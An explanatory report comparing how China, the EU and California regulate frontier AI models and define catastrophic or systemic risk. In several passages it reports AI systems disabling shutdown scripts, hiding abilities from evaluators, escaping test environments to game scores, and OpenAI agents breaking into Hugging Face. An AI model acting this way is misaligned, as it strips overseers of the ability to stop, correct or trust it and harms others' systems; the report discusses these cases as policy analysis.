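# How Chinese, EU and US rules address frontier models and catastrophic AI risk

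## Frontier models, catastrophic risk and the rules of the three jurisdictions

China, the European Union and the United States each have rules or guidance for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and the large-scale harm they could cause. These were developed between 2023 and 2026, and they differ in legal form as much as in content. In the EU, one regulation applies in every member state. In the United States, the binding rules on the subject come from individual states, California first among them. In China, the fullest official treatment of catastrophic AI risk is a guidance document, and the related binding rules mostly concern the content AI services show to the public.

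### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question, whereas an older system might only recognise faces. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, was a frontier model that year but far behind the frontier by 2026. Lawmakers therefore need a test that will still work on future models, and in the EU and the US they have mostly chosen training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

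Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). During training, the developer runs large amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. A common approximation for a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustment takes about four more. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

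The figures that recur in the rules are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26, ten times as much, in California. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, would reach 10^25 in about a month and would need more than nine months to reach 10^26.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, which is a large part of the measure's appeal to lawmakers, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) relays a report that the EU's figure of 10^25 floating-point operations was a compromise between 10^24 and 10^26, which rival camps in the European Parliament and the European Commission had pushed for.

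### Hosted models and open-weight models

Most people use a frontier model through an app or programming interface connected to its developer's servers, and the developer keeps the parameters private. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, fix a fault for all users at once, or shut the model down.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese developers have increasingly promoted such models, as The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports, while the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models private.

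Open and closed models have different safety problems, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the guidance of China's national cybersecurity standards committee, covers both. Other people can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and no repair reaches every copy. The vendor of a closed model writes the safety rules alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Openness can also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work.

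### The routes to catastrophe

Regulators in all three jurisdictions discuss a short list of ways in which a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe.

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: a model could give people the knowledge or practical help they lack to build or use one.
- Cyberattack: a model could find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, including flaws in power grids, hospitals or banks.
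- Loss of control: an AI system could act in ways that the people responsible for it can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop.

The European list also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Evidence for these routes is uneven. The Hugging Face intrusion involved an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, running on two OpenAI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes it as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation, and reports that experts considered it both a loss of control and a cyberattack. There is no comparable public case for biological risk. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged Brussels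 to use its new powers early, told Soares that regulators should not neglect biological risk merely because no visible "warning shot" has occurred.

### China: a guidance framework among binding rules

TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead regulator of online services. It published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), after versions in 2024 and 2025. The framework classifies AI risks and sets out matching technical and managerial measures. It covers flaws in the technology, misuse in particular applications, and effects on society, where TC260 includes the possibility that AI escapes human control.

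The passages on loss of control have become stronger with each version. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. In version 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of test environments into real external systems. This evidence is second-hand, but the drafters now treat loss of control as something that has begun. They also call for research into consensus norms on catastrophic AI risk, which implies that China does not yet have such norms. In the same paragraph, they make AI innovation and development the first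 priority.

The binding rules closest to this guidance are older and have a different purpose. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023, govern services that generate text, images or other content for the public in China. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register them with the cyberspace regulator after a security assessment, a procedure called filing.

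### The European Union: one regulation, a code and an office

The AI Act regulates AI of every kind, from recruitment software to toys, and its Chapter V covers general-purpose models. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, must also notify the Commission, and must assess and reduce the large-scale risks their models pose.

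Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet these duties. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it and Meta did not. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, order corrective measures, fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission says its first choice is technical dialogue with companies, with these powers in reserve.

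### The United States: state laws and a voluntary accord

Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. The main proposal in the House, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, uses the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 2 December 2026, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

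California nearly had a much stricter law than its present one. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which Chun and colleagues called arguably the strictest AI regulation. The legislature passed it at the end of August, after ten major revisions. The final text covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to adopt a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred the release of covered models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state's Attorney General could have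 sued.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its size test. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, while smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. This is a fair criticism of compute as a measure, but SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, keeps the 10^26-operation threshold. It drops the vetoed bill's ban on risky releases and its requirements for a shutdown capability and outside audits.

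SB 53 follows an approach from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts wrote at Newsom's request after the veto. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank: AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed, so the state should first generate evidence. Under this approach, companies design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies check their claims. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit severe risks, and to report critical incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

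Two other large states have followed with similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 brings back SB 1047's requirement for annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie observes that the White House has preferred voluntary safeguards. The chief example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed it. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but courts cannot enforce it.

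### The dates, 2023 to December 2026

In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. The duties and fines for general-purpose models still apply, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Enforcement began with letters, the first formal ones sent three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

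| Date | Jurisdiction | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2023 | China | Interim Measures for generative AI services take effect |
| 30 October 2023 | US, federal | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 9 December 2023 | EU | Parliament and Council reach a provisional deal on the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | China | Governance Framework 1.0 |
| 29 September 2024 | California | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
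| 20 January 2025 | US, federal | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 1 July 2025 | US, federal | Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
| 10 July 2025 | EU | Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | China | Governance Framework 2.0 |
| 29 September 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 53 |
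| 11 December 2025 | US, federal | Trump signs an order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws |
| December 2025 | New York | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53 takes effect |
| May 2026 | China | CAC and two other agencies issue a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk |
| 23 July 2026 | US, federal | Two House members, one from each party, introduce the FRONTIER Act |
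| 27 July 2026 | EU | Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin |
| 24 August 2026 | EU | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 14 September 2026 | China | Governance Framework 3.0 |
| 29 September 2026 | US, federal | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 19 November 2026 | US, federal | Representative Lori Trahan outlines a rewritten FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws survive |

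### Why the comparison is uneven

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 come from governments with very different powers. The AI Act applies in all 27 EU countries and covers any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. SB 53 is a state law that matters far beyond California because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there, but Congress could override it, and California has no foreign policy or national intelligence service to support it.

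Comparing China with the EU on the basis of either the Governance Framework or binding rules alone is misleading, because Chinese companies are subject to both, and the same regulator guides the drafting of the Framework and administers the binding rules. The Framework resembles the AI Act in ambition and is in places more explicit about machines that resist shutdown. China's binding rules appear to contain little on catastrophe, since the drafters of the Interim Measures had public content in mind. Chinese officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, The Standard reports, and a senior diplomat said in August 2026 that the country was accelerating research into broader AI legislation.

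The instruments also differ in age and purpose. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, the AI Office had held its powers for four, and version 3.0 of the Governance Framework was less than three months old. The AI Act grew out of European product-safety law, with fundamental rights added at the Parliament's insistence, so a regulator can take a model off the market as it might a dangerous appliance. According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, and a fair test of it is whether California learns something useful from the companies' disclosures.

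## Which harms count as catastrophic or systemic

Legal definitions of harm determine what a developer must look for before releasing a model. California's legislators set numerical thresholds for casualties and damage. The EU's definition depends on what the most advanced models can do and how far their effects could spread, while China's standards committee sorts risks by source.

### SB 53: more than 50 people or more than $1 billion

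Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
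- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 45 would pass the threshold. The definition covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release. A company therefore has to consider models it has never released, since thieves could copy them or they could cause harm inside the company's own network.

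The cyberattack route applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes attacks by a criminal who uses a model as a skilled assistant and approves each step, whatever the damage. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, had no such condition and also covered attacks in which the model only gave a human precise instructions.

SB 53's definition also has three exclusions. The first is risk from information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore cannot exclude a risk merely because a competitor's model provides the same information. The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

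### Systemic risk in the EU

Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk without using a casualty figure. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on the model.

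This makes the test partly relative. However serious a danger is, it is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities if a much weaker model already poses it to the same degree. But the harm need not come from one incident or through a fixed list of routes. The examples in Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discriminatory content, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

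A provider could spend a long time deciding which of these to study, and the Code of Practice settles part of the question. A company that follows its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

| Risk | What the provider has to consider |
|---|---|
| CBRN | The model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to design or obtain |
| Loss of control | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
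| Cyber offence | The model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | The model enables strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

The provider must also run its own process to identify further systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, risks to the environment and the concentration of power. Under the Code, a risk is more likely to count as systemic if, for example, the harm arrives faster than anyone can respond, sets off further harm or is hard to reverse.

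### The three classes in China's Governance Framework

The Governance Framework divides risks into inherent, application and derivative ones. Inherent risks are flaws in models, algorithms, training data, computing facilities and the software around them. Application risks arise when people use AI badly or maliciously, or when it fails in use. In version 3.0 they include agents that attackers hijack through their tools or memory, and robots that misread their surroundings and injure people. Derivative risks are AI's wider effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and the possibility that it escapes human control.

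These classes give little indication of severity. Under model safety, TC260 lists both "hallucination", in which a model makes things up, and models that break through security barriers and deceive their testers. Application risks range just as widely. For instance, TC260 describes how the failure of one machine in an automated warehouse or a network of connected vehicles could cascade until the whole system is paralysed. It calls this a systemic risk, meaning a failure that spreads between connected machines. This usage is unrelated to the EU's test of advanced capabilities.

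A separate system for grading severity first appeared in version 2.0, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes. The grades take account of where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Ten days after releasing that version, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard, according to Sheehan and Singer's (2025) analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They found the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and noted that its drafters wanted each sector's regulator to adapt it. Version 3.0 has five risk levels and detailed rules for each industry, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a column in the South Korean news outlet OhmyNews.

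The three grading factors describe the system and its use, while SB 53's figures describe the outcome. A hospital's diagnostic tool could receive a high grade because of where it operates, even if it could never kill 50 people at once. A very capable model that a laboratory uses only internally scores high on intelligence and low on scale, and the factors alone do not determine how to weigh the two.

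### How the Chinese wording changed

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) had only two classes of risk, inherent and application, as its headings show. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 also had the derivative class, but Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, dates that class to 2025, according to OhmyNews.

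In 2024, loss of control was the last item under "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. The drafters had in mind an AI that seeks power and might also become self-aware. Their technical remedies for ethical risks would do little against such an AI. They proposed filtering training data and checking outputs for discrimination, and having emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government and infrastructure.

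The 2025 version went further. Sheehan and Singer report that its new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first, with humans keeping the final decision at critical stages. The drafters also proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an expert explainer that the update brought existential risks into policy considerations.

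Version 3.0 lists the reports of disabled shutdown scripts and escapes from test environments under model safety, in an entry on behaviour that departs from what developers expect. According to version 3.0, such behaviour threatens people's ability to control a model, interrupt it and trust its safety tests. That last threat affects every regime, because developers assessing risks in California or Europe also depend on tests that a model might recognise and game. The cybersecurity section adds that an agent pursuing a legitimate task might decide by itself to launch an attack, which could in serious cases cause a large-scale incident without warning.

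The preface to version 3.0 also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve AI systems and so speed up their own development. TC260 says this acceleration is already visible, and calls for attention and vigilance over whether its pace and direction will outrun human foresight and control. The 2025 text mentioned only a possible leap in intelligence.

The wording on weapons, by contrast, was fairly concrete from the start. In 2024 the drafters warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. They told developers to keep sensitive data from these fields out of training sets and to trace how AI systems are ultimately used, to prevent weapons production. Version 2.0 described the danger as a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" and warned that extremists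 and terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through models that search outside sources as they answer. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgement that training modern AI inevitably involves dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and military uses. Version 3.0 includes every disaster risk on the American lists, according to OhmyNews.

The general principles in version 1.0 (2024) had no clause on catastrophic risk, while those in version 3.0 (2026) call for research into consensus guidelines on it. The drafters also broadened their promise of timely action, which first covered risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, to include risks to human survival and development. This is strong language for a document from a cybersecurity standards committee, but without agreed guidelines, developers have no threshold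 to measure a model against.

### Competing definitions of loss of control

All three regimes now use the idea of loss of control, but with slightly different meanings. In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University found no established Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) distinguishes two senses: a machine no longer operates according to the rules or to people's wishes, or people lose their ability to manage it. A model can show one without the other. For example, a trading program may break its instructions while staff can still switch it off.

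The Code of Practice defines loss of control by whether people can still direct, modify and shut down the model. SB 53 refers to a model evading the control of its developer or user, which suggests that the model does something to get away. If a company's monitoring failed and its engineers could no longer correct a widely used model that had done nothing to resist them, the situation would fit the Code's definition better than California's. Conversely, a model that defies its user while its developer can still shut it down arguably meets SB 53's wording but may not meet the Code's.

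Chinese documents use "loss of control" in both senses. Even in version 1.0, the term also covered ordinary failures in fields such as self-driving and medical diagnosis, caused by improper use or outside attack. The "operational loss of control" in the May 2026 policy on agents is close to this meaning. The Standard reports that the policy tells developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. Derivative risk in version 3.0, by contrast, includes AI escaping human control altogether. A Chinese official's statement about preventing loss of control may therefore concern either a software fault or the end of human authority over machines.

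Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception and other dangerous behaviour in AI systems, proposed a scale that grades events by severity and duration as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control. The Hugging Face intrusion would fall short of strict loss of control because it ended and people regained authority over the agents. Neither SB 53 nor the Code has comparable levels. Such a scale would let a regulator treat a brief escape as evidence about a worse one without calling it a catastrophe.

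### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to four hypothetical events. The entries for China show whether the Governance Framework lists the type of harm, because it has no agreed threshold for catastrophe.

| Event | SB 53: catastrophic? | EU: systemic? | Governance Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model materially helps a biological attack that kills 60 people | Yes, if the help is expert-level and not publicly available | Yes, as CBRN risk | Listed as weapons misuse |
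| Someone uses a model for mass manipulation of an election | No | Yes, if it depends on advanced capabilities | Listed as cognitive warfare |
| An agent escapes a test and does $200 million in damage | No, too little damage | Yes, as loss of control and probably cyber offence | Listed under model safety and cybersecurity |
| Many small harms add up | Usually no | Possibly, if the provider identifies the risk | Scattered over the classes |

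In the biological case, most of the argument in California would be about what kind of help the model gave. If it repeated a method from a textbook, the exclusion for public information would apply. If it worked out why the attacker's culture kept dying, the developer would have a much weaker defence, because published sources cannot diagnose a particular failed experiment. The actual death toll matters less, because SB 53 defines a risk that exists before the attack. A developer that could foresee its model helping to release a pathogen among thousands of people cannot defend itself on the ground that only 40 died.

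On the AI Act's wording alone, a provider could argue that a risk of sixty deaths in one town is not systemic because the effect would not spread "at scale". The Code removes most of this doubt by naming CBRN risk without requiring a minimum number of victims. The location could still matter under the Act, which refers to an impact on the EU market, whereas SB 53's definition has no geographical limit.

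The rules differ most clearly on the election case. Manipulating voters causes no deaths or property damage, and SB 53 does not list persuasion among its routes to catastrophic harm. The Code classes it as harmful manipulation, provided that the campaign depends on what advanced models can do. If the organisers needed only thousands of crude posts, which a much older model could write, their campaign might be illegal without being a systemic risk under the Act.

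Chinese drafters have addressed manipulation since 2024, when version 1.0 warned of "cognitive warfare", meaning AI-made propaganda that interferes in another country's internal affairs and social media bots that set the public agenda. OhmyNews reports that the term is still in version 3.0. The Code treats manipulation as a danger to democratic processes and the rights of the people it targets, whereas version 1.0 treats it as a danger to the sovereignty and social order of the state. Both definitions cover a foreign campaign to influence voters, but only the Code's covers a government that manipulates its own citizens.

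The escaped agent closely fits SB 53's list of routes, but the event is not catastrophic under the Act because $200 million in damage is only a fifth of the required $1 billion. It would also have fallen short of SB 1047's $500 million threshold. The developer still cannot ignore it, because an agent that has done $200 million in damage is good evidence that a similar one could do $2 billion, and the definition covers that foreseeable risk. Whether the company has to tell the authorities depends on separate definitions of an incident. Under the Code, the escape is relevant to loss of control, and to cyber offence if the damage came from hacking, with no minimum sum. It also matches what TC260's drafters wrote about agents that break through isolation to get a better test score.

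For the last case, suppose criminals use a model to defraud two million people of $1,000 each. The $2 billion total is twice SB 53's figure, but it comes from two million separate frauds. A prosecutor could try to argue that the whole campaign was one incident, and the Act does not define "incident". That argument would be harder still for harms with no single perpetrator, such as bad medical advice that a popular model gives to thousands of patients over a year. A human-run fraud would also fail to meet the requirement that the model act without meaningful oversight.

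European law is more open to treating cumulative harm as systemic, because its definition of systemic risk includes a model's reach. But fraud and bad medical advice are not among the four risks that providers always assess, so they are assessed only if the company's own process identifies them. In China, cumulative harms make up much of the list. Sheehan and Singer describe entries in version 2.0 on falling demand for traditional labour, weaker independent learning and emotional dependence on chatbots.

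### Disputes over the definitions

SB 53's thresholds exclude slow harm by design. The usual defence is that a law covering a few companies needs a threshold they can apply, and that other laws, such as California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, deal with everyday damage. This defence works well enough for fraud and bad advice, which are familiar problems with existing remedies, but less well for loss of control. If companies and public agencies gradually hand decisions to AI systems until nobody can take them back, there may be no single incident, and the result could be worse than harm that just passes the $1 billion threshold.

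SB 53's definition also handles near misses poorly. The law is meant to produce evidence for later laws, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, and an escape that does $200 million in damage would be among the most useful evidence California could get. The word "foreseeable" helps somewhat, because a careful developer will treat such an escape as a warning. A less careful developer can argue that the damage was well below the limit and that a larger escape remains speculative. SB 53 doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count as "material", so its exact figures depend on a vague condition.

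The opposite complaint applies to the EU. If discrimination, mental health, the environment and engineered pandemics can all be systemic risks, a company's safety staff may spend their time on the more familiar subjects. So far, company documents suggest that the Code's shorter list has more influence than the Act's long one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, names cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control as its key categories. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an American group that tests AI systems, is about "potential catastrophic risks" and draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter. These documents show how companies organise their work, but not how many people they assign to each risk. On this evidence, companies are less likely to neglect the worst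 cases than the broader harms, which they can treat as a formality.

The EU's broad definition of systemic risk also lacks a scale of severity, so a provider and the AI Office can agree that manipulation is a systemic risk and still disagree about how much of it is unacceptable. California's legislators set thresholds for physical harm and property damage but left out elections.

The objection to the Chinese list is more political. Besides loss of control, the list includes threats to "ideological security" and the effects of foreign export controls. The passage on export controls has become more accusatory. In 2024 it said that certain countries "may use" coercive measures to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. In 2026 TC260 states that certain countries do use them, adds services to the list, and still classifies the problem as an inherent risk of AI, which is an odd category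 for another government's trade policy. OhmyNews reports that the appendix on trustworthy AI also includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, and concludes that in China AI risk means technology slipping out of the order of state and society.

A sudden loss of chips or software updates can still make systems less safe, however the list classifies it. A long list also need not reflect disagreement about the worst dangers. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said in a Reuters story carried by The Standard that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in how they frame and prioritise them. The difference in priorities matters more, however. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They observed that control of politically sensitive content had been the main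 driver of China's binding AI rules, and they did not expect that to change. They also point out that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Communist Party's control, so the leadership has its own reasons to take the danger seriously.

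## Which models and developers each regime reaches

The EU, California and China use different criteria to decide which companies their rules cover. The EU classifies models, mainly by training compute. California applies a compute test to the model and a revenue test to its developer. China's rules cover companies that offer generative AI services to the public, regardless of how much compute went into them.

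### The EU: a presumption above 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have two tiers. For the lower tier, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute, provided that the model can produce language or turn text into images or video. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would qualify, but a model that can only transcribe speech would not, because it lacks generality.

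The upper tier consists of models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission counts compute used for the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run and 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards its successes. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold, although neither stage does so alone.

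The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because providers plan their computing use in advance, under the guidelines they should estimate training compute before the main training run starts. The AI Office can therefore receive a notification months before the model is finished.

When notifying the Commission, a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The natural evidence is test results, for example ones showing that an inefficient training run produced a model well behind the leaders. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the upper tier.

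The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must weigh: the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and its reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The provider can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after designation, and must give new reasons.

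The guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. If the original model has systemic risk and the company cannot find out its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24. This spares thousands of small firms from duties meant for laboratories. However, removing a powerful model's safety training takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so doing it does not make someone a provider of the model.

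### SB 53: 10^26 FLOP and $500 million

SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run intended to use that much compute.

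SB 53 is less strict than the EU rules on companies that build on other people's models. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The total exceeds 10^26, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself used or intends to use. On that reading, the start-up is not covered. It would not be a new provider under the EU guidelines either, because 2 × 10^25 is less than a third of the operations used to train the original model. If it added 4 × 10^25, it would become a new provider in the EU but still not be covered by SB 53.

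Most of the law's requirements apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that meets the compute test and had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company that meets only the compute test still has to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell Cal OES about critical incidents. Revenue includes that of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a conglomerate cannot stay under the threshold by putting its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales.

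Revenue is an odd measure of how dangerous a laboratory might be. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would be exempt from the duty to publish a safety framework until its revenue reached the threshold. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover such a company because it has no compute threshold and applies to developers that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a laboratory can build, though a spending test would also cover companies that spend heavily on models that pose little danger.

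Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also reports critics' concern that companies will stop training just short of 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. The concern about compute seems weak for the leading laboratories, which compete on capability and would lose far more by training a smaller model than by writing a safety framework. It is more realistic for a second-tier company that would gain little from the last few per cent of compute. In July 2026 The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* advised firms that develop or deploy large models to run a threshold analysis. This is easy for a firm that knows how much compute it used in training, but harder for one that builds on a model whose developer keeps the figure secret.

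The version of New York's RAISE Act that Reason Foundation describes covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of about $100 million, and smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. The deal under which Governor Hochul signed the act moved it towards California's $500 million revenue threshold.

### China: services to the public

The Interim Measures of 2023 apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst who writes about Chinese AI, says in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the key question is whether a service is offered to the public. Some duties begin before launch, such as the security assessment and filing for services that could shape public opinion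 or mobilise people. Others, such as labelling AI-made content, continue afterwards.

China's generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public, regardless of training compute. They cover a small firm's public chatbot running on a model trained with 10^22 FLOP, but not a model trained with 10^27 FLOP that its developer uses only internally. Public availability is a suitable trigger for content rules, because a weak model can spread a banned article as well as a strong one, but it is a poor guide to which models might help someone build a pathogen.

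TC260's Governance Framework covers powerful models. Its principle of "risk-oriented and agile governance" calls for measures that match a system's grade for use, intelligence and scale. Unlike the EU and California rules, the principle doesn't specify an amount of training compute. Version 3.0 treats computing power as something to protect, since attackers could exploit flaws in chips and scheduling software to tamper with models, steal parameters or hijack a training job.

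TC260's list is not limited to these three factors, because the Chinese text ends it with a word meaning "and so on". A regulator could therefore treat training compute as evidence of intelligence. China's draft export controls do contain a compute trigger, but they apply to technology that leaves the country.

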